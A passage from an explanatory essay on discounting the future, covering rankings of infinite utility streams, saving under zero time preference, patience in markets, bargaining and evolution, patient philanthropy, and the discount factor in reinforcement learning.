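Ramsey's modified sum relies on the strong assumption that enjoyment has a limit and that the agent can approach it fast enough. If enjoyment falls short of the limit by 1/t in year t, the shortfall shrinks towards zero, but the total still grows without end. The economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that the modified sum can fail in this way too.

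### Running totals, averages and discount factors close to 1

In 1965 Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared plans without requiring their total utilities to be finite. Under the *overtaking criterion*, one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of utility is never lower. Two units a day is therefore better than one, even though both totals grow without limit. The criterion doesn't require a ceiling on utility.

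The overtaking criterion leaves some plans unranked. Suppose plan A gives 2, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and plan B gives 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on. A's running total is ahead by 2 after the first day, B's is ahead by 1 after the second, and the lead alternates forever. The criterion also retains some impatience. A plan that gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has the same total as that plan delayed by a day, but it ranks higher under the criterion because its running total is always ahead.

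An agent could instead compare *average reward*, the utility per period that a plan approaches in the long run. This is easy to calculate, and it ranks any two plans that settle into a steady pattern. It also throws away everything that happens only finitely often. Consider three plans:

- Take 100 units today and 1 unit on every later day.
- Take nothing today and 1 unit on every later day.
- Take nothing today and 2 units on every later day.

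The first two both average 1 unit a day, so an agent that looks only at averages has no reason to pick up the 100, and would have none if the gain were a million.

*Blackwell optimality*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, avoids this. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor δ close enough to 1. The plan with 100 units today beats the plan with nothing today by 100 at any discount factor, so a Blackwell-optimal agent chooses the 100 units if those are its only options. The third plan gives up those 100 units for an extra unit on every later day. The extra units are worth δ/(1−δ), which exceeds 100 once δ is above 100/101, or about 0.990, so the third plan is Blackwell optimal when all three are available.

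Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists if the agent can face only finitely many situations and has finitely many actions. The agent can then discount at a factor above the threshold and still get the policy that a perfectly patient agent would want. But it has to know where the threshold lies. With δ at 0.98, the agent in the example would take the 100 and give up a unit a day forever. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training language models to reach correct answers in fewer steps.

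The table compares the three criteria, with Blackwell's applied to pairs of plans.

| Choice | Average reward | Overtaking | Every δ close enough to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a day or 1 a day | 2 a day | 2 a day | 2 a day |
| 100 today or nothing today, then 1 a day | Tie | 100 today | 100 today |
| Plan A or plan B | Tie | No ranking | Plan A |
| The growing fund, spent in year 10 or year 20 | Tie | Year 20 | Year 20 |

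None of the three criteria gives a best year to spend the fund. If the agent compares long-run averages, spending it in any year is no better than never spending it, because a single gain averages out to zero over an infinite future. Under the other two, spending it a year later is always better. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply, because the fund can grow to infinitely many sizes.

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, rank plans by the limit of their discounted difference as δ rises to 1. For plans A and B that limit is 1/2, which is also the average of A's leads of 2 and −1. Their criterion ranks the plan worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on equal to the same plan a day late, so it removes the trace of impatience. Under this criterion, an agent that doesn't discount still loses something by delaying a whole stream of utility by one period. It loses the stream's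 average utility per period, provided the average exists. Someone who would enjoy 1 unit every other day forever should accept half a unit to compensate for starting a day later.

Even this criterion can't rank every pair of plans. Suppose one plan gives 1 unit a day and another gives nothing, then they swap for the next 10 days, swap back for the next 100, and so on. As δ approaches 1, the plan with the higher discounted total keeps changing.

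### What no ranking can combine

These gaps arise from requiring two properties that each look harmless, not from a failure to find the right formula. *Equal treatment* means that swapping the utilities of any two dates leaves a plan equally good. *Sensitivity* means that a plan gets better whenever some date improves and none gets worse. Three groups of theorems show what an agent must give up to have both.

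Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, also required the ranking to be complete, so that it compares every pair of plans, and *continuous*, so that tiny changes in a plan cannot cause jumps in the ranking. No ranking satisfies all four conditions. The conflict is easiest to see if two plans count as close when they agree for a long time from the start. By equal treatment, a single good day tomorrow is as good as a single good day a million days from now. But the plan with the distant good day agrees for almost a million days with a plan that has no good days. As the good day moves further off, continuity requires its value to approach zero, so the good day tomorrow must also be worth nothing, which violates sensitivity. The theorem still holds if the distance between two plans is the largest gap between them on any one date, but this short argument does not work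 there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diamond credited the proof to Yaari.

An obvious response is to drop continuity, and the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking with the other properties then exists. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such ranking can be expressed by giving each plan a number, with better plans always getting higher numbers. Their proof does not assume continuity, and the result holds even if each day can only be good or bad.

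A sketch of their proof starts by assigning every fraction between 0 and 1 its own date. For each number x between 0 and 1, plan x has good days only on the dates of fractions below x. Adding one more good day to plan x must raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. For any larger number y, plan y has infinitely many good days that plan x lacks. Equal treatment lets us move the added day to one of those dates without changing the score, so plan y still scores higher than plan x with its extra day. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

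An agent might compare plans in pairs instead of scoring them. Svensson's proof that a suitable ranking exists uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one item from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proves that the weaker axioms behind nearly all of economics and classical analysis are not enough to show that such a ranking exists. He also proves that no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to have the required properties. His result assumes completeness, equal treatment and some sensitivity to improvements. If utility can take any value between 0 and 1, it is enough to assume that a plan gets better when every date improves, but if each day is simply good or bad, the result needs the full version of sensitivity.

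Zame also argued, wrongly, that any ranking of this kind would treat almost all pairs of plans as ties. In a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen describe a complete ranking that has both properties and almost no ties. They confirm that Zame's other theorems stand, so their ranking cannot be written down as a usable rule either.

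Every method that an agent can actually follow therefore lacks some desirable property. Discounting doesn't treat all periods equally, average reward ignores changes confined to finitely many periods, and overtaking leaves some pairs of plans unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) also prove, in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, that no numerical score can represent the overtaking ranking.

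Such results are a weak reason for a positive ρ, though many economists have taken them as one. Greaves thinks the most powerful practical reply is Partha Dasgupta's, that any positive rate satisfies the theorems, however small. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year would do, and it would make no difference to climate policy. It would make no difference to the growing fund either, which needs a discount rate above 2%. Incompleteness also seems tolerable. An agent with an incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, but it doesn't contradict itself, and it may never have to choose between the options in those pairs.

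### Does neutrality demand ruinous saving?

A more practical complaint is that an agent with a ρ of zero would live in poverty for the sake of a rich future. Ramsey anticipated this. In his example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Bliss is at 8 units of utility and spending £200 gives 3, which leaves a gap of 5. An extra pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a unit, so saving £300 makes the two sides of his rule equal. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

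If the return r is constant, the best share of income to save is (r − ρ)/(ηr), which becomes 1/η when ρ is zero. An agent with an η of 2 then saves half its income, whatever the return.

The best share of income to save rises towards 100% as η falls towards 1. At 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, and there is no best plan. For about the first 160 years, someone who saves 90% of their income at a 5% return has a lower running total of utility than someone who saves 50%, but after that their total is always higher. Saving 99% overtakes saving 90% after about a thousand years. As with the growing fund, every share is beaten by a higher one, but saving everything means consuming nothing.

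The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that a zero ρ could require people to save more than two thirds of their income, and treated this as a reason to discount. Greaves compares his objection with the complaint that utilitarianism asks the rich to give nearly everything to the poor. The demand to save is harder to accept, because the people who gain from the sacrifice would be richer than those who make it even without it.

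One answer is to raise η, since an η of 4 lowers the share saved to a quarter. But η can't be chosen just to get a comfortable saving rate, and the value of 1.2 from the leaky-bucket example implies saving 83%.

A better answer is that the very high saving rates come mostly from assuming a constant return on capital, as did the 98% of income that Stern's values implied saving. Greaves notes that technical progress lowers the best rate of saving, and a standard growth model shows by how much. Suppose that capital earns a third of all income, that its return falls as it accumulates, and that better technology raises consumption by 2% a year. With η at 2 and ρ at zero, an agent following the Keynes–Ramsey rule stops adding capital per unit of output once the return has fallen to 4%. Capital is then worth about 8.3 years' income, and keeping it growing at 2% takes a sixth of income. In general,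 the long-run share of income saved is 1/(3η).

| Curvature η | Share saved, constant return | Share saved in the long run, falling return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% |

The figures on the right are not unusual, since some countries, such as China, have saved 40–45% of their income. An agent that starts with little capital may still have to save more than this at first, so the objection still has some force for poor societies.

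Others accept the high figures but deny that anyone is obliged to act on them. A person can believe that later utility is just as valuable as present utility without being committed to producing as much value as possible, so a generation may be entitled to keep more for itself than the best plan would leave it. The objection also has much less moral force when a single long-lived agent saves for its own future, because nobody is sacrificed for anybody else.

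Discounting can also be ruinous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economy that needs both machinery and an exhaustible resource such as oil. With any positive ρ, the best plan lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, whereas consumption can rise indefinitely if ρ is zero. Koopmans concluded that it is foolish to fix ρ before checking what it implies for the economy being modelled. That seems right as advice about models, though it counts against confident discounters as much as against Ramsey.

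### Delay on the largest scale

For an agent that doesn't discount, each year of delay in reaching a good future means losing whatever a year of that future would have contained. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated this loss for delays in settling space. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that each star can power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these figures, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

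Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His conclusion depends on a utilitarian view that counts the absence of possible people as a loss, so someone who counts only people who will exist anyway can reject it without discounting anything.

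Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that a patient civilisation might deliberately wait far longer. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will cool to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees as the universe expands, so a given store of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its resources early, then shut down most of its activity until the universe is colder. They offered this as an explanation of why we see no aliens.

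Their store of energy is like the growing fund, except that there is a best date to use it. Physicists expect the cooling to level off after something over a trillion years, and waiting gains nothing after that. Waiting that long still takes extreme patience, because a 10³⁰-fold gain over that time is growth of only about 6 billionths of one per cent a year. By the forester's rule, any higher discount or hazard rate would make it better to compute at once. Stern's 0.1% is more than ten million times that rate, although a civilisation spread over many galaxies might face a much smaller hazard.

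Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the physics doesn't justify waiting. The proposal assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by sending it into the cosmic background. But the present universe is full of matter far from maximum disorder, which can absorb the computer's errors at a rate of one bit for one bit. That rate doesn't depend on the background temperature and will be the same in a trillion years. If they are right, the store does not grow. A civilisation with a ρ of zero would then be indifferent about when to use what it had safely gathered, and any risk of losing it would be a reason to use it sooner.

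## Do patient agents do better than impatient ones?

A civilisation can wait for a colder universe only if nobody else wants its resources. Where agents compete, many people expect the patient ones to do better, because whoever saves more today will own more later. Economists have proved versions of this, but under conditions that often don't hold, and natural selection favours some impatience.

### Who ends up with the wealth

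Ramsey ended his 1928 article by guessing that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that his argument covered only an economy already in a steady state. Robert Becker proved that version in 1980 for households that cannot borrow.

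The proof follows from the Keynes–Ramsey rule. Suppose one household has a ρ of 1% a year and all the others have 5%. The patient household keeps saving as long as capital earns more than 1%, and its saving lowers the return by making capital more plentiful. When the return reaches 1%, the patient household stops adding to its wealth. At that return the others would rather spend their capital than keep it, so they end up with none and live on their wages.

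Households that live only on wages can still live above bare subsistence. If capital earns a third of all income and the economy has just two households with equal wages, the patient one, which owns all the capital, receives twice as much as the other, before the cost of replacing worn-out machinery. But Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if people can borrow freely against their future income, everyone except the most patient household eventually consumes nothing.

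Whether an economy reaches Becker's end state depends on how the model treats time. When households decide once per period, the less patient ones repeatedly run out of capital but may rebuild it in between, and wealth can move in cycles or chaotically. Mitra and Sorger prove that when households decide continuously, as in Ramsey's own model, the most patient one owns all the capital from some date onwards.

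#### Two savers

A simpler case shows how quickly a patient saver can become richer than an impatient one. Two savers earn the same return and have logarithmic utility (an η of 1), so each spends a share 1 − δ of their wealth every year and keeps the rest invested. With yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, they spend 1% and 5%. The ratio of the patient saver's wealth to the other's therefore grows by about 4.2% a year (0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042), whatever the return. The table assumes they start with equal wealth.

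| Year | Patient saver's wealth, relative to the other's | Patient saver's spending, relative to the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 39 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 62 | 12 |

Over a century, the ratio of the patient saver's wealth to the less patient one's grows about 62-fold. A patient saver who began with 1% of their joint wealth would then own 38% of it. But the patient saver also spends less than the other for the first 39 years.

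#### When markets select for patience

In real markets people also bet on what will happen, so a patient investor can lose money through bad judgement. Blume and Easley (2001), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with complete markets, where people can insure against every event. They found that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in the long run, while attitudes to risk do not matter. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

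ln δ − Σ p·ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes in a period, where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct and grows as those beliefs become less accurate. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin, and one, with a discount factor δ of 0.95, knows that it is fair. The other, with a δ of 0.99, can believe that heads has a 60% chance and still drive the first out of the market, but at 70% the mistake outweighs the patience. The two effects balance at about 64%. In the 60% case, market prices come to reflect the survivor's mistaken belief, so a market can favor a patient trader over one with more accurate beliefs.

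Blume and Easley also assume that total resources stay within fixed limits. If the economy keeps growing quickly, the curvature of utility, η, can matter too. At a return of 5%, the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives consumption growth of 1% a year to someone with a ρ of 1% and an η of 4, and 3% to someone with a ρ of 2% and an η of 1. The less patient person eventually consumes more because their lower η makes them more willing to postpone consumption.

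Incomplete markets can reverse the result. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) gives an example in which one agent lives entirely off initial savings and the other receives an uncertain income that the single available asset cannot fully insure. The agent living off savings can be eliminated despite being slightly more patient and having correct beliefs. In other cases, neither agent is eliminated, but each repeatedly comes close to consuming nothing. The paper also shows that in most economies where incomes follow a simple random pattern, an agent with a dependable income cannot be eliminated, however impatient.

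People other than the most patient can also hold wealth if newcomers keep entering the economy without any capital. In the model in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025), the return on capital can then stay high enough for this to happen. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from Becker's outcome to this one.

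Richer people tend to discount less steeply in experiments, but that is weak evidence that patience made them rich. Tannira and Bettencourt show how poverty can produce the same pattern. Suppose two people both have a ρ of 1%, both need $10,000 a year to survive, and value only what they consume above that, with an η of 2. One consumes $12,000 a year and the other $100,000. The poorer one would need a return of 13% to choose to save enough for consumption to grow by 1% a year, while the richer one would need only 3.2%. Someone who ignored the subsistence level would conclude that the poorer person was far more impatient.

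### Bargaining

Patience also helps people who have to agree on how to divide something. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Rubinstein considers two players who share a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal in the next period. They take turns until they agree, and each period of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by that player's discount factor.

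Let x be the share that player 1 gets when she proposes and y the share that player 2 gets when he does. She has to offer him only as much as waiting for his own turn is worth to him, so 1 − x = δ₂y. In the same way, he offers her 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If her discount factor is 0.9 and his is 0.8, she gets 0.2/0.28, or 71%. If the factors are swapped, she gets 0.1/0.28, or 36%. Making the first offer helps a little: when both factors are 0.9, the player who makes it gets 53%. If offers follow each other quickly enough, this advantage disappears, but patience still helps. With very rapid offers and yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient player gets 68% whoever begins.

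The players agree on the first offer, so the patient player never has to wait. She gains because her opponent knows that she could. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round of delay, a small difference in those losses determines who gets almost all of the pie. A proposer who loses 2% of the pie per round against an opponent who loses 3% takes all of it. If the losses are reversed, the proposer gets only 2%.

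People do not divide pies this unequally. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the result, and that players tended to reject unequal offers. Patience on both sides can even be harmful. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, what the players receive during a dispute depends on how they treat each other, as in a strike. If both are patient enough, they may delay agreement even though they are fully rational and know everything about each other.

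#### Language models as negotiators

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, but in the main experiment both sides' prompts stated both discount factors. The experiment could therefore test whether the models used the patience they were assigned, not how patient they are by default.

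The more patient side usually did better, though by much less than theory predicts.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in shares, but the factors in that calculation explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total. Those factors did not include which company made the model, which also mattered. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers' average share was 70% with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's.

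Unlike Rubinstein's players, the models waited before agreeing. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory, and after discounting they lost about a third of the possible gain. When two OpenAI models of different strength negotiated, the stronger one earned more as a seller, partly by holding out longer.

A firm can tell its agent to bargain with a discount factor different from the firm's own. It seems unwise to assume that a higher, more patient factor always gets a better deal, although Rubinstein's formula suggests it should. When the firm's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when told to use 0.9. As buyers, three did best with 0.9, four with the true factor and two with 0.4. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers when told to be less patient.

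### Repeated dealings

Two agents who meet repeatedly can both gain from patience. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single meeting, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

If they expect to meet indefinitely, each can promise to cooperate until the other defects and to defect forever afterwards. Continued cooperation is worth 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

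3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. No harsher threat is available, because a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so less patient players cannot keep up full cooperation. They may still manage something worse by taking turns to exploit each other. A player whose turn it is to get 0 will accept it in return for 5 in the next round as long as δ is at least 0.25.

The δ in these formulas has to include the chance that the players meet again. Someone who weights the next round at 0.9 but thinks it has a 50% chance of happening has an effective factor of 0.45 and will defect. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

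Here one player's patience helps little unless the other is patient too. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 cannot rely on cooperation from one with a factor of 0.4, because the impatient player would break the agreement. Two patient players may also fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to defect every time, defecting is the best reply at any discount factor.

### Should a philanthropist wait?

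A donor who cares equally about people at all times could do more good by investing money and giving it away later. The economist Philip Trammell makes this case in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …* (2020), an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris. Invested at 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 after a century and $17 million after two. Later donors will also know more. Two hundred years ago, for example, nobody could have known that mosquito nets prevent malaria. Finally, it would be a coincidence if now were the best time in history to spend the money.

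Trammell uses land as an example of how people price the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, which implies a discount rate of about 2.3% a year if rents stay constant. A patient buyer can therefore leave the first hundred years to impatient people and buy the right to use the land from then on for about 10% of the full price.

Other funders complicate the decision. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell considers funders who support the same cause but discount at different rates. In the simplest cases, the impatient ones pay for everything early on and the patient ones pay for everything later. The impatient funders have a first-mover advantage, since they can spend freely now and leave later needs to others. A patient funder still gains from acting on its own discount rate instead of a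 higher one, and the proportional gain typically grows without limit as its share of the total budget shrinks. This is because a small patient funder adds little to what impatient funders already provide today, but may be almost alone in providing for later.

#### Objections to waiting

A fund may not survive. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a critical reply to Trammell, questions whether any legal structure can protect a fund for centuries. It quotes his example in which a conqueror has a 0.5% chance of seizing an endowment each year, so the endowment has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Trammell argues that such losses happen together. If one conquest destroys a billion small endowments, their failures are evidence about only one event. This is a fair point about the historical record, but it also means a donor gains little safety by dividing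 money among many funds in the same country.

A hazard of 0.5% only lowers a return of 5% to about 4.5% in expected value. There is still a case for waiting, but it depends increasingly on a few funds that become enormous while most disappear. A donor who would rather be fairly sure of doing some good has reason to give earlier.

A fund can also survive but stop serving its purpose. Later trustees may spend it on themselves, or may follow the founder's wishes too faithfully. The Rhodes Scholarships, for example, were originally only for men. Waiting for better knowledge helps only if the trustees are free to act on it, and that freedom also lets them depart from the fund's purpose.

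The opportunities may also disappear. A reader commenting on *A simple case for patient philanthropy* supposes that other donors will fully fund the best charities within five years, leaving anyone who waits with less effective options. Helping people will probably also cost more if the world becomes richer. If that cost rises by 2% a year, a fund earning 5% a year can achieve about 18 times as much after a century, instead of 131 times. A cause with a deadline, such as AI safety, may need the money before then.

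*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* treats extinction, expropriation, changing values and changing opportunities as parts of one discount rate, which a donor should use even if ρ is zero. If these parts add up to 2% a year and η is 1, a donor acting alone should spend 2% of the fund each year. A patient philanthropist would then give slowly, but would not wait centuries to start.

There is also a political objection. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* warns that such funds would concentrate wealth and power, and reports the philosopher David Thorstad's view that the law in most Western democracies forbids them. Becker's model suggests a limit to that concentration, but it isn't a reassuring one, because patient owners' saving pushes the return down towards their own discount rate only as they come to hold most of the capital. A small fund earning 5% can grow large, but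 it cannot count on that return once it owns much of the economy.

### What natural selection favours

If patience always won, evolution should have produced very patient animals. In biology, however, an organism competes by leaving descendants, and one that waits too long may leave none. Tannira and Bettencourt credit Alan Rogers and others with showing that selection favours discounting at the rate

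mortality + population growth

Selection favours discounting later offspring because the parent may die before it breeds and because, in a growing population, a later offspring makes up a smaller share of the total. If mortality and population growth are both 1% a year, a child born 25 years from now counts for about 61% as much as one born today. If mortality stays at 1% but the population shrinks by 1% a year, the two effects cancel out and selection favours no discounting.

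By the forester's rule, an animal should delay maturing as long as its future fertility rises faster than mortality and population growth combined. Suppose fertility is proportional to the age at which the animal matures, so that it rises at a rate of 1/t at age t. If mortality and population growth total 25% a year, the animal should mature at age four. If a new predator raises the total to 50%, it should mature at age two, and a more patient rival that still waits until age four will leave fewer descendants.

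The effect is small for a long-lived species. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model of a human-like life, extra fertility adds most to a person's evolutionary success at about age 26.4, slightly before fertility peaks at 27.2. This kind of selection can explain mild impatience, but not the much steeper discounting that experimenters measure.

Natural selection and markets favor different amounts of patience because success is measured differently in each. In Blume and Easley's model, agents live forever, and the successful ones are those who still have a share of consumption in the limit. An animal that kept growing instead of reproducing would resemble a saver who never spent anything, but the saver would look successful, while the animal would leave no descendants.

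### Being rewarded and being right

A Humean, who thinks no basic preference is contrary to reason, can accept all these results and remain impatient. Anyone who says the patient saver does better because she is 62 times richer after a century is judging the two plans mainly by year 100. Spending 5% a year is the better plan by the impatient saver's own weights. Even if we count every year's logarithmic utility equally, his running total stays ahead for about 78 years. Being poorer in year 100 gives him a reason to change only if he ought to care more about that year, and he and the neutralist disagree about whether he ought to.

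The rewards in bargaining and cooperation are harder for an impatient agent to dismiss, because they arrive early. Rubinstein's impatient proposer immediately gets 36% of the pie, while a patient one would immediately get 71%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a δ of 0.4 values steady cooperation at 5 and steady defection at only 1.7, but nobody can trust him to cooperate. Judged by his own discount rate, he would gain from hiring a patient negotiator or signing a contract that punishes him for defecting. He therefore has reason to act patiently in some dealings, even if he doesn't care any more about the distant future.

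Selection can't settle the moral question either. The discount rate that evolution favors depends on how fast a population is growing, which has no bearing on how much a later person's pain matters. The market doesn't favor good aims, since a patient tyrant's wealth compounds as fast as a patient philanthropist's. But if returns stay above the discount rates of the most patient people, their aims will have more and more influence, and people who share the aims of the impatient may want to save for that reason alone.

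## How does discounting work in agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Competition shapes how patient animals and savers become, but an engineer who trains an AI agent sets its patience directly, with a single number. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the *reward*. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the pieces on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors. It then takes an *action*, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. A cleaning robot might gain 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and lose 10 if its battery runs flat. Training adjusts the agent's policy to make the expected value of

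r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

as large as possible. This is Samuelson's sum with rewards in place of utility, and γ is the discount factor δ under another name.

Many training methods rely on Bellman's equation. In *temporal-difference learning*, for example, the agent keeps an estimate of the discounted reward it will collect from each state onwards, and corrects it after every step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent values its present state at 5. It takes an action, gets a reward of 1 and arrives in a state it values at 6. The first state now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the agent raises its estimate part of the way from 5 towards 6.4. Over many corrections, the value of a distant reward spreads back to earlier states, multiplied by γ at each step.

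### Steps and seconds

The discount factor γ applies once per step, however long the step lasts. If γ is 0.99 and each step takes one second, a reward 69 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

| γ | Effective horizon | Time to half weight, one step a second | Time to half weight, ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
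| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 11.5 minutes | 69 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1.9 hours | 11.6 minutes |

If an engineer speeds up a robot's controller from one decision a second to ten but leaves the discount factor γ at 0.99, the robot discounts future rewards ten times as fast. To keep the original rate per second, she has to raise γ to the tenth root of 0.99, or about 0.999. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to the way a yearly interest rate exceeds a monthly one. Small changes in γ also matter a great deal when it is near 1. For example, raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards worth 11% more.

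### Why engineers discount

One reason to discount is to keep the sum of future rewards finite in tasks with no last step, such as routing internet traffic. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100.

Another reason to discount is the risk of interruption, which works like the blackbird's risk of crows. A 1% chance at each step that the run will end justifies a γ of 0.99. But few robots have a 1% chance of breaking down every second, so this risk seldom justifies the values engineers use.

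The third reason is that a shorter horizon can protect an agent from its own mistakes. In the main experiments on this, reported in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues separated the discount factor a designer uses to judge an agent from the one the agent uses to plan. They generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. The agent estimated how each world worked from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random moves, then planned with its estimates. They always judged the result with γ at 0.99. When data were scarce, the agent did better if it planned with a lower factor, and the best factor rose as the data increased.

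A plan that looks many steps ahead combines many uncertain predictions, so it may look excellent only because the agent has misjudged one of them. A lower γ reduces this risk because fewer policies can look best. If the rewards are known and γ is zero, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each state, whatever it believes about the consequences. With γ close enough to 1, different beliefs about the consequences can make almost any policy look best. In a world of this size, that includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

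Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that temporal-difference learning with γ at 0.9 gives the same estimates as learning with γ at 0.99, rewards 10% larger, slightly smaller corrections and a penalty on large estimates. The penalty, 0.05 times the square of each estimate, discourages the agent from valuing a state highly on little evidence.

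Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots and judged each agent by its total undiscounted reward. After 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. So an agent that ignored most of the future during training could earn more total reward. But the best value varied widely between tasks, and an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's parameters sometimes worked better than a lower γ.

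More recent theory relates the best horizon to the kind of task. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, show that a short horizon does little harm when the agent's actions hardly affect which state comes next. For example, if a website's recommendations today have no effect on what its visitors will want tomorrow, the program choosing them can use a γ of zero. Lefebvre and Durand argue that a short horizon may also suit agents that see only part of their surroundings, because several states then look the same and the effects of different actions are harder to tell apart. This holds only if a policy based on what the agent can see also works well in the underlying world, and they acknowledge that the bound they derive is often loose.

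### Should γ be part of the goal?

Jiang and colleagues treated the designer's discount factor (γ) of 0.99 as defining the goal, and the agent's lower factor as a means of reaching it. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that γ should not define the goal in tasks that continue indefinitely, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre.

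In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two routes. The left one gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and the right one gives 2 on the fifth. If both routes return to the starting point after five steps, the right one averages 0.4 per step and the left one 0.2. But the reward of 2 comes four steps later than the reward of 1, so the agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is more than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above 0.841. At 0.8, it goes left every time and collects half the reward it would get by going right.

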